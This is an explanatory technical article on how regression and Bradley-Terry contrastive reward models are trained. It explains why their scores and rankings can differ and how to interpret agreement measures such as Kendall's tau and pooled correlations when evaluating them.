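# Regression and contrastive reward models: how they are trained, why their scores can disagree, and what this means for evaluation

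## How reward models are trained from ratings and from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that stands in for a human judgement of the response. Developers train reward models on two main kinds of human judgement. A regression reward model learns to predict the ratings that annotators give to individual responses, on a scale such as 0 to 4. A contrastive reward model learns from comparisons, in which annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt and the model learns to score the preferred response higher. Developers nearly always train contrastive models with the Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons.

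A regression model and a contrastive model may rank the same responses differently. Both aim to predict what people think of the responses, but their training procedures penalise different mistakes. This matters to anyone who grades responses with a single reward model, because the grades may depend on which kind they chose.

### What the scores are for

Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow requests. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model.

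Reward model scores have other uses too. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method on the same principle, rejection sampling, in which the language model trains further on the top-ranked responses. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how developers at NVIDIA used scores to discard synthetic dialogues below a fixed threshold and to rank responses from several models, making new preference pairs. They also used the scores for evaluation. A test model's responses to synthetic prompts scored higher on average than its responses to real users' prompts, so they concluded that the real prompts were harder.

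Best-of-n sampling only requires the reward model to order responses to the same prompt correctly, but using a fixed threshold or comparing scores between two sets of prompts requires a score of 3 to mean the same thing for every prompt.

### How the network produces a score

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector for each, the hidden state. In a chatbot, an output layer turns the hidden state of the last token into probabilities for the next one. A reward model has a much smaller output layer, a linear head, which turns that same hidden state into a score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes it as

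r = w · h + b

where h is the final hidden state, w a vector of weights and b a constant. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model h has 4,096 entries, so the head is a tiny part of the network. The last token serves because the model reads from left to right, and only there does the hidden state depend on the whole prompt and the whole response. Training usually adjusts the entire network along with the head.

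Regression and contrastive reward models can have identical architectures. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with a linear layer on the end-of-response token. The two kinds differ in their training labels and loss function.

### Regression training

Ratings can come from human annotators, as in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a public NVIDIA dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more did so if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points.

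Getting people to agree on such ratings takes a good deal of work. In the first round of collection, agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It reached 0.791 only after NVIDIA and its vendor had clarified the guidelines, dropped unreliable annotators and discarded about half of all annotations. The ratings are also less absolute than the scale suggests. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because the researchers found that this gave better calibrated scores, and the score for one response may depend partly on the other.

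Training then goes as follows. The network receives a prompt and one response, and the head outputs a prediction. The loss is the squared error:

loss = (score − rating)²

The derivative of the squared error with respect to the score is 2(score − rating), so each training step moves the score towards the rating, with a stronger push when the gap is larger. The formula doesn't include the other response to the same prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues averaged this loss over batches of 128 examples, went through the data twice, and kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on held-out ratings.

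With five attributes, the head has five outputs, and the loss is the sum of their squared errors. Ranking responses requires a single number, so someone has to pick one output or choose weights to combine them. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that the extra outputs help because a network that must predict verbosity separately is less likely to mistake length for quality. That is plausible, but when Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a second regression model on helpfulness alone, it did slightly better on a standard benchmark than the one trained on all five attributes. The other four attributes also differ in how much information they add to the helpfulness rating. In HelpSteer2, correctness has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so the two ratings are largely redundant. The correlation is 0.50 for coherence, 0.18 for complexity and 0.06 for verbosity.

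### Contrastive training

Contrastive training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. After rating both responses to a prompt, the HelpSteer2 annotators also compared them on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero, or indicated that neither was valid. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues averaged the three closest answers for each pair. They dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

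The same people gave both kinds of label, so the two can be compared directly. They mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the stated preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. Direct comparisons therefore capture preferences that are lost on a whole-number rating scale.

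Converting ratings into comparisons also loses information. Many datasets contain only ratings, and developers turn them into pairs by calling the higher-rated response the winner. As Wang, Xiong and colleagues point out, a pair with ratings 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair with ratings 2 and 3. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried such pairs in early experiments and found them comparatively poor data for training a Bradley-Terry model.

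The Bradley-Terry model itself dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, the textbook's chapter on the subject, derives the training loss from there. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A. The result depends on nothing but the difference between the scores:

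P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half. Training looks for the network that makes the annotators' recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the negative log of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

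The derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(gap)) with respect to the chosen response's score and 1 − σ(gap) with respect to the rejected response's score. Each training step therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally, in proportion to the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected response being preferred. The push is close to its maximum when the model orders the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to zero when it orders the pair correctly and confidently.

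In a real network, the scores cannot change independently because they are computed from shared weights. In the head, the constant b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so it receives no training signal. Training moves the weights w along the difference between the two hidden states, h(chosen) − h(rejected). If only the head is updated, this always widens the gap between that pair's scores, but both scores may rise or both may fall.

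### Both losses on one pair

For example, annotators might rate two responses to the same prompt, giving A a 4 and B a 2, and prefer A. A half-trained reward model might score A at 3.0 and B at 2.5.

The squared error is (3.0 − 4)² = 1 for A and (2.5 − 2)² = 0.25 for B, a total of 1.25. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the gap between the two scores, 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5. The model's probability that A wins is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, so the loss is −ln σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474.

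Now let each loss move the scores directly, with a step size of 0.1. Under squared error A goes from 3.0 to 3.2 and B from 2.5 to 2.4; A moves twice as far because its error is twice as large. Under Bradley-Terry both scores move by 0.038, A up and B down. Three possible states of the model show where the two losses lead:

| Scores of A and B | Squared-error loss | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
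| 3.0 and 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.474 |
| 4.0 and 2.0 | 0 | 0.127 |
| 6.0 and 4.0 | 8 | 0.127 |

When the scores are 4.0 and 2.0, regression training no longer changes them. The Bradley-Terry loss is still above zero and still pushes the scores apart, though less strongly than at smaller gaps. If only one choice were recorded for the pair, training on this loss would keep widening the gap indefinitely. Disagreement among annotators limits the gap. If three in four prefer A, for example, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. The bottom row differs from the one above it by a prompt offset, a constant added to all scores for one prompt, which does not change the Bradley-Terry loss.

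### What "contrastive" means here

Lambert defines a contrastive loss as one computed from a comparison between two or more examples, whereas an ordinary loss treats each example independently. Bradley-Terry training fits this definition because its formula uses only the difference between two scores. The term "contrastive" can mislead because it also describes image-text models such as CLIP, which are trained differently. Those models turn pictures and captions into vectors, and their loss pulls matching vectors together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

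By this test, paired data do not make a loss contrastive, and a squared error does not make it regression in the sense that matters here. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tried several alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss on one set of pairs, and two of them make the point well. Their "margin mean squared error" penalises the squared distance between the score gap and a fixed margin. It has the shape of a regression loss, but it sees only the gap, so it is contrastive. Their cross-entropy variant treats the chosen response as a "yes" and the rejected response as a "no", and scores each separately. It uses pairs and is not contrastive at all. (None of the alternatives beat plain Bradley-Terry overall.)

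Other variants keep the contrastive form but also use how strongly the annotators preferred the winner. Meta's Llama 2 subtracted a margin m inside the sigmoid, −log σ(gap − m), so that a stronger preference needs a wider gap to reach the same loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed multiplying the ordinary loss by m instead, which gives pairs with a stronger preference more weight in training. If the preference in the example above has strength 2, the loss is 1.70 with the margin and 0.95 with scaling, compared with 0.474 for the plain loss. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with scale.

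### Three released models

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was trained purely by regression. Wang, Dong and colleagues put a five-output head on a language model with 340 billion parameters and trained it on the HelpSteer2 ratings with squared error. A later NVIDIA model with a similar name, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, combines regression with training on comparisons. It came out of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which reports the best results from training a regression model on helpfulness first and then continuing from it with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss.

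Skywork-Reward (2024) is a series of contrastive reward models. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it, replaced the final layer of each with a randomly initialised head, and trained them for two passes with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. A successor series, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, followed in 2025.

Of the 81,973 pairs used to train the 2024 models, 59,539 come from Magpie, a collection of synthetic prompts and responses. Another reward model, ArmoRM, rather than a person, scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses. Another 7,221 pairs come from HelpSteer2, where the preferred response was chosen by its helpfulness rating. So about four fifths of the comparisons used for contrastive training are derived from scores for single responses. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM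 often rated responses from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. They considered this a bias and subtracted a small constant from the weaker models' scores before selecting pairs.

ArmoRM is harder to place. Its name stands for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, and people often file it under regression, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues used both kinds of training to build it:

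1. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 reward model from an earlier paper, which four of the five had co-written, and froze it. That model had learned from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. On its hidden states they fitted 19 linear outputs by ordinary regression. The targets were ratings from eight datasets, among them helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Some of the ratings came from people and others from GPT-4.
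3. Most of the 19 outputs rose with verbosity. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each, large enough to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset.
4. They trained a small gating network that reads only the prompt and returns 19 non-negative weights with a sum of 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected outputs. A prompt that invites harmful answers can thus give safety a large weight, and a mathematics problem can give it a small one.

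The gate was trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. ArmoRM's 19 outputs were therefore trained by regression, while the hidden states they are computed from and the weights that combine them come from contrastive training. Comparing Skywork-Reward with ArmoRM is a poor test of contrastive against regression training, both because ArmoRM mixes the two methods and because it labelled most of Skywork's data.

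### Measures of agreement

Raw scores from two reward models are rarely comparable. Nadaf ran Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM on the same kinds of preference pairs and found average score gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 for Skywork-Reward and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, whose 19 outputs Nadaf's library averages by default. Measures of agreement between reward models therefore must not depend on the scale of the scores.

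Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which a reward model scores the preferred response higher. It measures how often the model agrees with the people or other models that labelled the pairs. RewardBench, the benchmark that most of these developers report, consists of 2,985 such pairs.

The other measures compare two lists of scores, and all run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one list is plotted against the other. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the scores' ranks, so it depends only on their order. Kendall's tau is the share of all response pairs that the two models order the same way, minus the share that they order differently.

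Suppose one model gives four responses the scores 8, 3, 2 and −5, and another gives them 3.6, 3.1, 3.3 and 1.0. The models disagree only about which of the two middle responses is better. They order five of the six pairs the same way, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman correlation is 0.80. Pearson correlation is 0.93, because both models score the last response far below the rest, and that response has a large effect on the correlation.

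## Why the two training losses can order the same responses differently

Two reward models can give the same response very different scores and still rank responses in the same order. For example, one model's scores might always be twice the other's plus three. Whenever a higher score on one model means a higher score on the other, the models differ only in scale. Best-of-n sampling then selects the same response with either model, but it may select different responses if the models rank them differently. The choice between squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss can change only the scale of the scores, or it can change the order of the responses.

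### Levels and units

Because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the gap between two scores, it leaves their general level open. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x, and let c(x) be any function of the prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves in one line that adding c(x) to every score changes nothing:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

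The gap, the predicted probability and the loss all stay the same. The function c can vary arbitrarily between prompts. For example, it could add 50 to the score of every answer to a mathematics question and subtract 20 from the score of every poem. A trained network still has some score level for each prompt, but no label directly constrains that level, so it comes from the network's starting weights and from how its shared weights generalise.

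Under squared error an offset matters. If the scores of A and B miss their ratings by e(A) and e(B), adding c to both makes the loss

(e(A) + c)² + (e(B) + c)²

This is lowest at c = −(e(A) + e(B))/2, the offset that makes the average error for the prompt zero. In the earlier example, the responses had ratings of 4 and 2 but scores of 6.0 and 4.0. Both errors were 2, so the best offset is −2, which restores the scores to 4.0 and 2.0.

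An offset c never changes the order of responses to one prompt. It can reorder responses to different prompts, which affects fixed thresholds and any correlation pooled over many prompts. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would limit the offsets, because c would differ between the two responses and no longer cancel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) recommends collecting such comparisons for a different reason. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should label them correctly more often.

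The two scores also have different units. A regression gap of 1 means one point on the rating scale. A Bradley-Terry gap is the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer the higher-scored response, so a gap of 1 means they prefer it 73% of the time. If every rater gives A a 4 and B a 3, the regression gap is 1, but the Bradley-Terry gap has no upper limit because they all prefer A. A small difference in quality that everyone agrees on can therefore produce a larger Bradley-Terry gap than a big difference that people disagree about.

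### One quality score behind both labels

In the simplest case, the two losses should order responses the same way. Suppose each response has a single true quality, ratings equal that quality plus an error that averages zero, and annotators prefer A to B with probability σ(quality of A − quality of B). With enough data and a flexible enough network, a model trained with squared error learns the mean rating, which equals the quality, and one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns the differences in quality. Both models therefore rank the responses to a prompt by quality.

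Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the contrastive loss. Each response has a fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution that is the same for all pairs. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone model of 1927. A 60% preference then corresponds to a utility gap of 0.25 rather than 0.41, but the order of the responses is the same.

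Many uses of a reward model only require it to rank responses correctly. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency and prove a bound on it without the logistic assumption. They assume that each response has a true utility and that the probability of annotators labeling a pair correctly is one half when the utilities are equal and rises with the difference between them. If a model's ordering matches the labels on at least a fraction 1 − δε of pairs, where ε is below 0.15 and δ is between 0 and 1, then it matches the true order on at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − κ − δ. The term κ is the share of pairs on which annotators fall below a certain level of reliability, which depends on ε.

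The result concerns only the order of the scores, so it applies to both regression and contrastive models, but its conditions are hard to meet. With ε and δ both at 0.05, a model must match 99.75% of the labels, and annotators must be right at least 97.3% of the time on nearly every pair. Even then, the result guarantees the right order for only about three quarters of pairs. In the same paper's illustration, annotators label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly, depending on their skill and on how much the responses vary, and no model can match 99.75% of labels that noisy.

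Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, start from squared error. They assume that every response has a true score and that the Bradley-Terry formula turns those scores into the true preference probabilities. The sigmoid is never steeper than 1/4, so an error in the gap between two scores shifts the predicted probability by at most a quarter as much. The error in the gap is in turn the difference between the errors on the two responses. From this they derive

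average error in preference probability ≤ ¼ √(2 × MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the model's scores and the true ones. An MSE of 0.25 would limit the average error in probability to about 0.18.

The factor of 2 also requires that the errors on the two responses are not negatively correlated, an assumption the proof leaves out. A regression model can easily violate it. Suppose that the true scores of two responses are always one point apart and that a network gives both responses the average of those scores. Each score is off by 0.5, so the MSE is 0.25, but one score is too high and the other too low. The network predicts a preference of 0.50 when the true preference is σ(1) = 0.73, an error of 0.23. Replacing the 2 with a 4 makes the bound hold for any pattern of errors, and the bound in this example is then 0.25.

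That network has a low squared error but cannot order a single pair. In general, a model misorders two responses only if its error in estimating the quality gap between them is at least as large as the true gap. Low squared error therefore helps preserve the order of responses that are far apart in quality but guarantees little about close ones. Correct ordering also doesn't require low squared error. A contrastive model with a prompt offset of 100 can have an MSE of 10,000 and still predict every preference correctly.

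Zhang and colleagues prove a second link, for a network with one contrastive output and several regression outputs computed from the same hidden states. If the preferences and the attribute ratings are positively correlated, the average regression score is at least c times the contrastive score minus a constant, where c is at least zero. The proof replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared one. A higher contrastive score can raise this lower bound, but the regression score may lie anywhere above it. For example, if c is 0.5 and the constant is 1, two responses with contrastive scores of 5 and 3 have lower bounds of 1.5 and 0.5. Their regression scores could still be 1.6 and 3.0, which would reverse their order.

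### Mean ratings and majorities

These guarantees depend on each response having one true score. Raters who want different things may not share one. Suppose that 100 people rate two responses and that each would prefer the response they rated higher:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 60 people | 4 | 3 |
| Rating from the other 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean rating | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 40% |

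Squared error is lowest when each score equals the response's mean rating, so a regression model scores B a full point above A. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.6, which puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would not make the models agree, because each already minimizes its own loss.

The regression model also cannot recover which response the majority prefers, because pooled ratings do not record which two ratings came from the same person. The same 60 fours and 40 zeros for A, and 60 threes and 40 fours for B, could instead come from 40 people who give both responses a 4, 20 who give A a 4 and B a 3, and 40 who give A a 0 and B a 3. The mean ratings are still 2.4 and 3.4, but if a tie counts as half a win, A now wins only 40% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry gap changes from 0.41 to −0.41.

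In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater applied. They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poorer families. The information is a small nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the rest, so its mean value is high, but responses that include it lose most comparisons. A model trained on comparisons would therefore score those responses lower.

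Comparisons cannot in general reveal which response has the higher mean value. Suppose everyone values response A at 0. In one population, half the people value response B at 3 and half at −1, so its mean is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its mean is −1. In both populations, B wins half its comparisons with A. A method that learns only from comparisons must therefore rank A and B the same way in both populations, so its ranking by mean must be wrong in at least one.

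Disagreement among raters does not always have this effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry order matches the order of the means if the deviations from the mean are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and a mild condition on small differences holds. Normally distributed noise with equal variance meets these conditions. They fail when only some responses are divisive, as in the table above, where A is divisive and B is not.

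How often the two losses order responses differently therefore depends on the dataset and on how its developers turned ratings into pairs. In HelpSteer2, stated preferences closely track differences in helpfulness ratings, so reversals are probably uncommon. But the dataset excludes the most disputed pairs, where reversals are most likely. If developers label the response with the higher mean rating as the winner, as they did for part of Skywork's training data, the labels don't record which response most raters preferred. With enough data, a contrastive model trained on such pairs should reproduce the order of the means.

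### More than two responses

With three or more responses, the Bradley-Terry order can also differ from the majority's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it follows the Borda count, which here means a response's average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value. The result holds because the loss is at its minimum when each response's predicted wins add up to the wins that annotators recorded for it. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins, so the response with more recorded wins must have the higher score.

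An example from their proof has three responses. A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and everyone who values B at 1 values A at 0. C has a value of 2 for everyone.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Wins against A | – | 40% | 40% |
| Wins against B | 60% | – | 10% |
| Wins against C | 60% | 90% | – |
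| Average share of wins | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Fitted Bradley-Terry score, with C set to 0 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

A has the highest mean and beats both B and C more than half the time, yet B gets the highest Bradley-Terry score because it beats C so often. The fitted scores imply that B would beat A 54% of the time, although it wins only 40%. No three scores can reproduce all three observed percentages, so the fitted scores are a compromise among them.

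In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each alternative a number *a* between 0 and 1. Its value was *a* if *a* was below 0.8. Above that, its value was 2*a* or zero with equal probability, so the mean was always *a*. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the mean. The alternative at 1.0 has the highest mean, but the Borda formula ranks it below every alternative between 0.45 and 0.8.

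Language-model datasets match the theorem's assumptions only loosely. Many contain two responses per prompt, so the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. Others pair the best response with the worst, which makes the pairs far from random.

The order also depends more on the type of label than on the loss formula. Sun and colleagues propose replacing Bradley-Terry with a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's loss is not contrastive, but with random pairs it ranks responses by the Borda count too, because the probability that a response wins is its average share of wins.

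### Choosing between the mean and the majority

Whether B or A should rank higher in the first table depends on what the score is for. If the ratings measure benefit or harm, and a point means about the same to each rater, the mean is the natural choice because it takes into account the 40 people for whom A is useless. The mean suits the grant example and safety judgements in which a minority of raters have noticed a serious danger.

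To predict which of two responses a randomly chosen user would pick, 60% is the right answer and the mean is irrelevant. A developer who wants to win head-to-head votes should train on comparisons.

Comparisons also remove differences in how people use the rating scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that replacing each person's rating of a response with its percentile among all that person's ratings, and then averaging across people, gives the Borda count. Someone who uses only 3 and 4 therefore has as much influence as someone who uses the whole scale. But extreme judgements lose weight, because a rater who finds a response dangerous can place it last but cannot indicate how much worse it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard this as a drawback in the grant example and a protection elsewhere, since a model that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

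Raters can manipulate both methods to get the result they want. Under the Borda count they can misreport their order of preference, and under the mean they can give a zero to any response they want ranked low.

A single number can be the wrong summary when the labels mix different criteria. In a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, annotators judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the labels do not record which criterion was used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on each half and on both together, then used them to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. The experiment had no regression model, so it does not show that mean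 ratings would have done better.

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response, with a wide spread where the labels conflict. In one version, ranking responses by a low point on that distribution instead of its average cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

### Effects of limited data

Even where the two orders would agree in the end, real training sets are small enough for the losses to lead to different places.

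A tie in ratings trains a regression model to give both responses the same score. Developers of contrastive models often discard ties, as NVIDIA did with HelpSteer2. Discarding them makes people's preferences look stronger than they are. If 50 of 100 annotators see no difference, 30 prefer A and 20 prefer B, dropping the ties gives A a 60% win rate and a score gap of 0.41. Counting each tie as half a win gives 55% and a gap of 0.20. A ranks above B either way, but a network that never trains on ties gets no direct signal to give equally good responses similar scores. However, squared error also pulls scores together when annotators rated the responses equally but preferred one.

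**Outlying ratings.** Under squared error, a single stray rating can have a large effect. Suppose three people rate two responses. Two give A a 4 and B a 3, while the third misreads A and gives it a 0 and B a 3. The mean ratings are 2.67 for A and 3 for B, so regression puts B ahead, although two of the three raters preferred A. Under Bradley-Terry, the sigmoid saturates, so the gradient from one pair on either score never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however badly the model misorders the pair. This limits the influence of a careless rater, but also that of a careful rater who has found a disastrous mistake.

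Because the contrastive loss saturates, its gradient on each score has a magnitude of only 0.12 when the model already scores the better response 2 points higher. Squared error keeps correcting both scores until they match their ratings. If average ratings vary a lot from prompt to prompt, a small network may lower its squared error mostly by learning which prompts get high ratings, and only slightly by learning which response is better.

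**Sparse comparisons.** The Bradley-Terry model was designed for competitors that meet many times. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from competing language models. There, 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so N responses provide N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model avoids needing that many by inferring each response's score from the results for similar responses.

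Sun and colleagues prove that this works given enough comparisons, for a network that takes as input a fixed vector of d numbers describing each prompt and response. The result requires the true reward to be a sufficiently smooth function of that vector, and convergence can be extremely slow. With d = 4,096 and moderate values for the smoothness terms, the main factor in their error bound shrinks as n^(−0.001), where n is the number of comparisons. Real data may vary along far fewer dimensions, but the theorem alone guarantees little for datasets of ordinary size.

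The problem is worse when pairs are lopsided, because comparing the best response with the worst gives little information about how to rank several good ones. If A beats a poor response 98% of the time and B beats it 99% of the time, their implied scores are 3.89 and 4.60 above the poor response's. With 100 comparisons each, that gap comes from a single vote. Near an even split, a change from 50% to 51% moves a score by only 0.04. This affects ratings less because each good response has its own target, though many good responses may share a rating of 4.

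Contrastive losses that use the strength of each preference can change the order, but the Llama 2 loss, −log σ(gap − m), still puts A first for the 100 raters in the first table. If the strength m is the difference between a rater's two ratings, it is 1 for the 60 who prefer A and 4 for the 40 who prefer B. The loss is then lowest when A scores about 0.35 higher than B. The extra strength of the preferences for B has little effect because the sigmoid limits each preference's influence on the scores, however large m becomes.

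Multiplying the loss by m, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed, instead moves the minimum to a gap of ln(60 × 1 / (40 × 4)) = ln 0.375, or −0.98, which puts B ahead. If each person's preference enters the loss separately and its strength equals the rating difference, the order for a single pair always matches that of the mean ratings, because the response with the greater total preference strength scores higher. NVIDIA's stated preferences stop at 3 and enter the loss as averages, so the match with its regression model is only approximate.

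## What a low correlation between two reward models can and cannot show

Two reward models can disagree for reasons unrelated to their training losses. The correlation between their scores depends on which responses they score, whether the calculation pools responses to different prompts, and how much the scores vary between repeated runs of the same training. Any of these could produce a correlation of 0.5 between a regression model and a contrastive model, even if squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss led to the same ranking on average.

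### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Suppose that each model scores three responses to each of two prompts:

| | Regression scores | Contrastive scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Prompt 2 | 2, 3, 4 | −1, 0, 1 |

Within each prompt the correlation is 1, so best-of-n sampling would pick the same response with either model. Across all six responses, the correlation is −0.16. The regression model scores the second prompt's responses one point higher on average than the first's, while the contrastive model scores them four points lower. The numerator of the correlation is −2, the sum of 4 from agreement within the prompts and −6 from the opposed averages. Dividing it by √(5.5 × 28) gives −0.16.

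Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, so a low pooled correlation may come entirely from such offsets between prompts. A high pooled correlation can also hide disagreement within prompts. Suppose the regression model scores three responses to one prompt 1, 2, 3 and three responses to another 11, 12, 13, while the contrastive model scores the same responses 3, 2, 1 and 13, 12, 11. The pooled correlation is 0.95, although the models rank the responses to each prompt in opposite orders. The correlation could be this high if both models gave higher scores to any answer to an easy question.

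Researchers can remove the offsets by computing the correlation for each prompt and averaging the results, or by subtracting each prompt's mean score and then pooling the scores. The second method gives more weight to prompts whose scores are widely spread. Neither method is very informative with only two responses per prompt. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation for each prompt is either 1 or −1, and the average is Kendall's tau for those pairs.

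Averages over many prompts can agree even when individual scores do not. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, borrows a distinction from machine translation research between segment-level evaluation, which tests whether a metric orders individual pairs of outputs correctly, and system-level evaluation, which tests whether it ranks whole systems correctly. Suppose two reward models both score one chatbot 0.2 points above another on average, but the gap on a single prompt varies with a standard deviation of 2, independently for each reward model. On almost half of the prompts, they will disagree about which chatbot did better. Over 2,000 prompts, the average gap has a standard error of 0.045, so both will almost certainly rank the same chatbot first.

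### From accuracy to agreement

Developers usually publish a reward model's pairwise accuracy and not its correlation with other models. If two models have accuracies a and b and make their mistakes independently, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

disagreement = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Kendall's tau = 1 − 2 × disagreement = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

| Accuracy of each model | Disagreement if mistakes are independent | Kendall's tau | Possible range of tau |
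|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 0.64 | 0.60 to 1 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.25 | 0 to 1 |

Any two models that are 75% accurate will have a tau of 0.25 if their mistakes are independent, even if both are regression models. A tau of 0.25 therefore doesn't by itself show that two models are very different.

The last column does not assume that the models' mistakes are independent. Disagreement is lowest when the more accurate model makes only mistakes that the other also makes, and it then equals the difference between a and b. For models that are right at least half the time, disagreement is highest when they never make the same mistake, and it then equals (1 − a) + (1 − b). On the part of RewardBench that compares good responses with great ones, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.2% for their regression model trained on helpfulness and 80.3% for their plain Bradley-Terry model.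 With those accuracies, tau could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.92, and would be 0.41 if the mistakes were independent, so accuracy alone does not determine how closely the two models agree.

Disagreement between two reward models limits how accurate they can both be. If they disagree on 30% of pairs and every pair has a right answer, their error rates must add up to at least 30%. At least one model is therefore wrong on 15% of pairs or more, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

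In practice, mistakes are rarely independent, because some pairs are harder than others. Two models that both get the same 80% of pairs right and guess independently on the rest are each 90% accurate, but they disagree on 10% of pairs, rather than the 18% expected if their mistakes were independent. Wrong labels have a similar effect. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and both models are always right, each has a measured accuracy of 90% and they never disagree.

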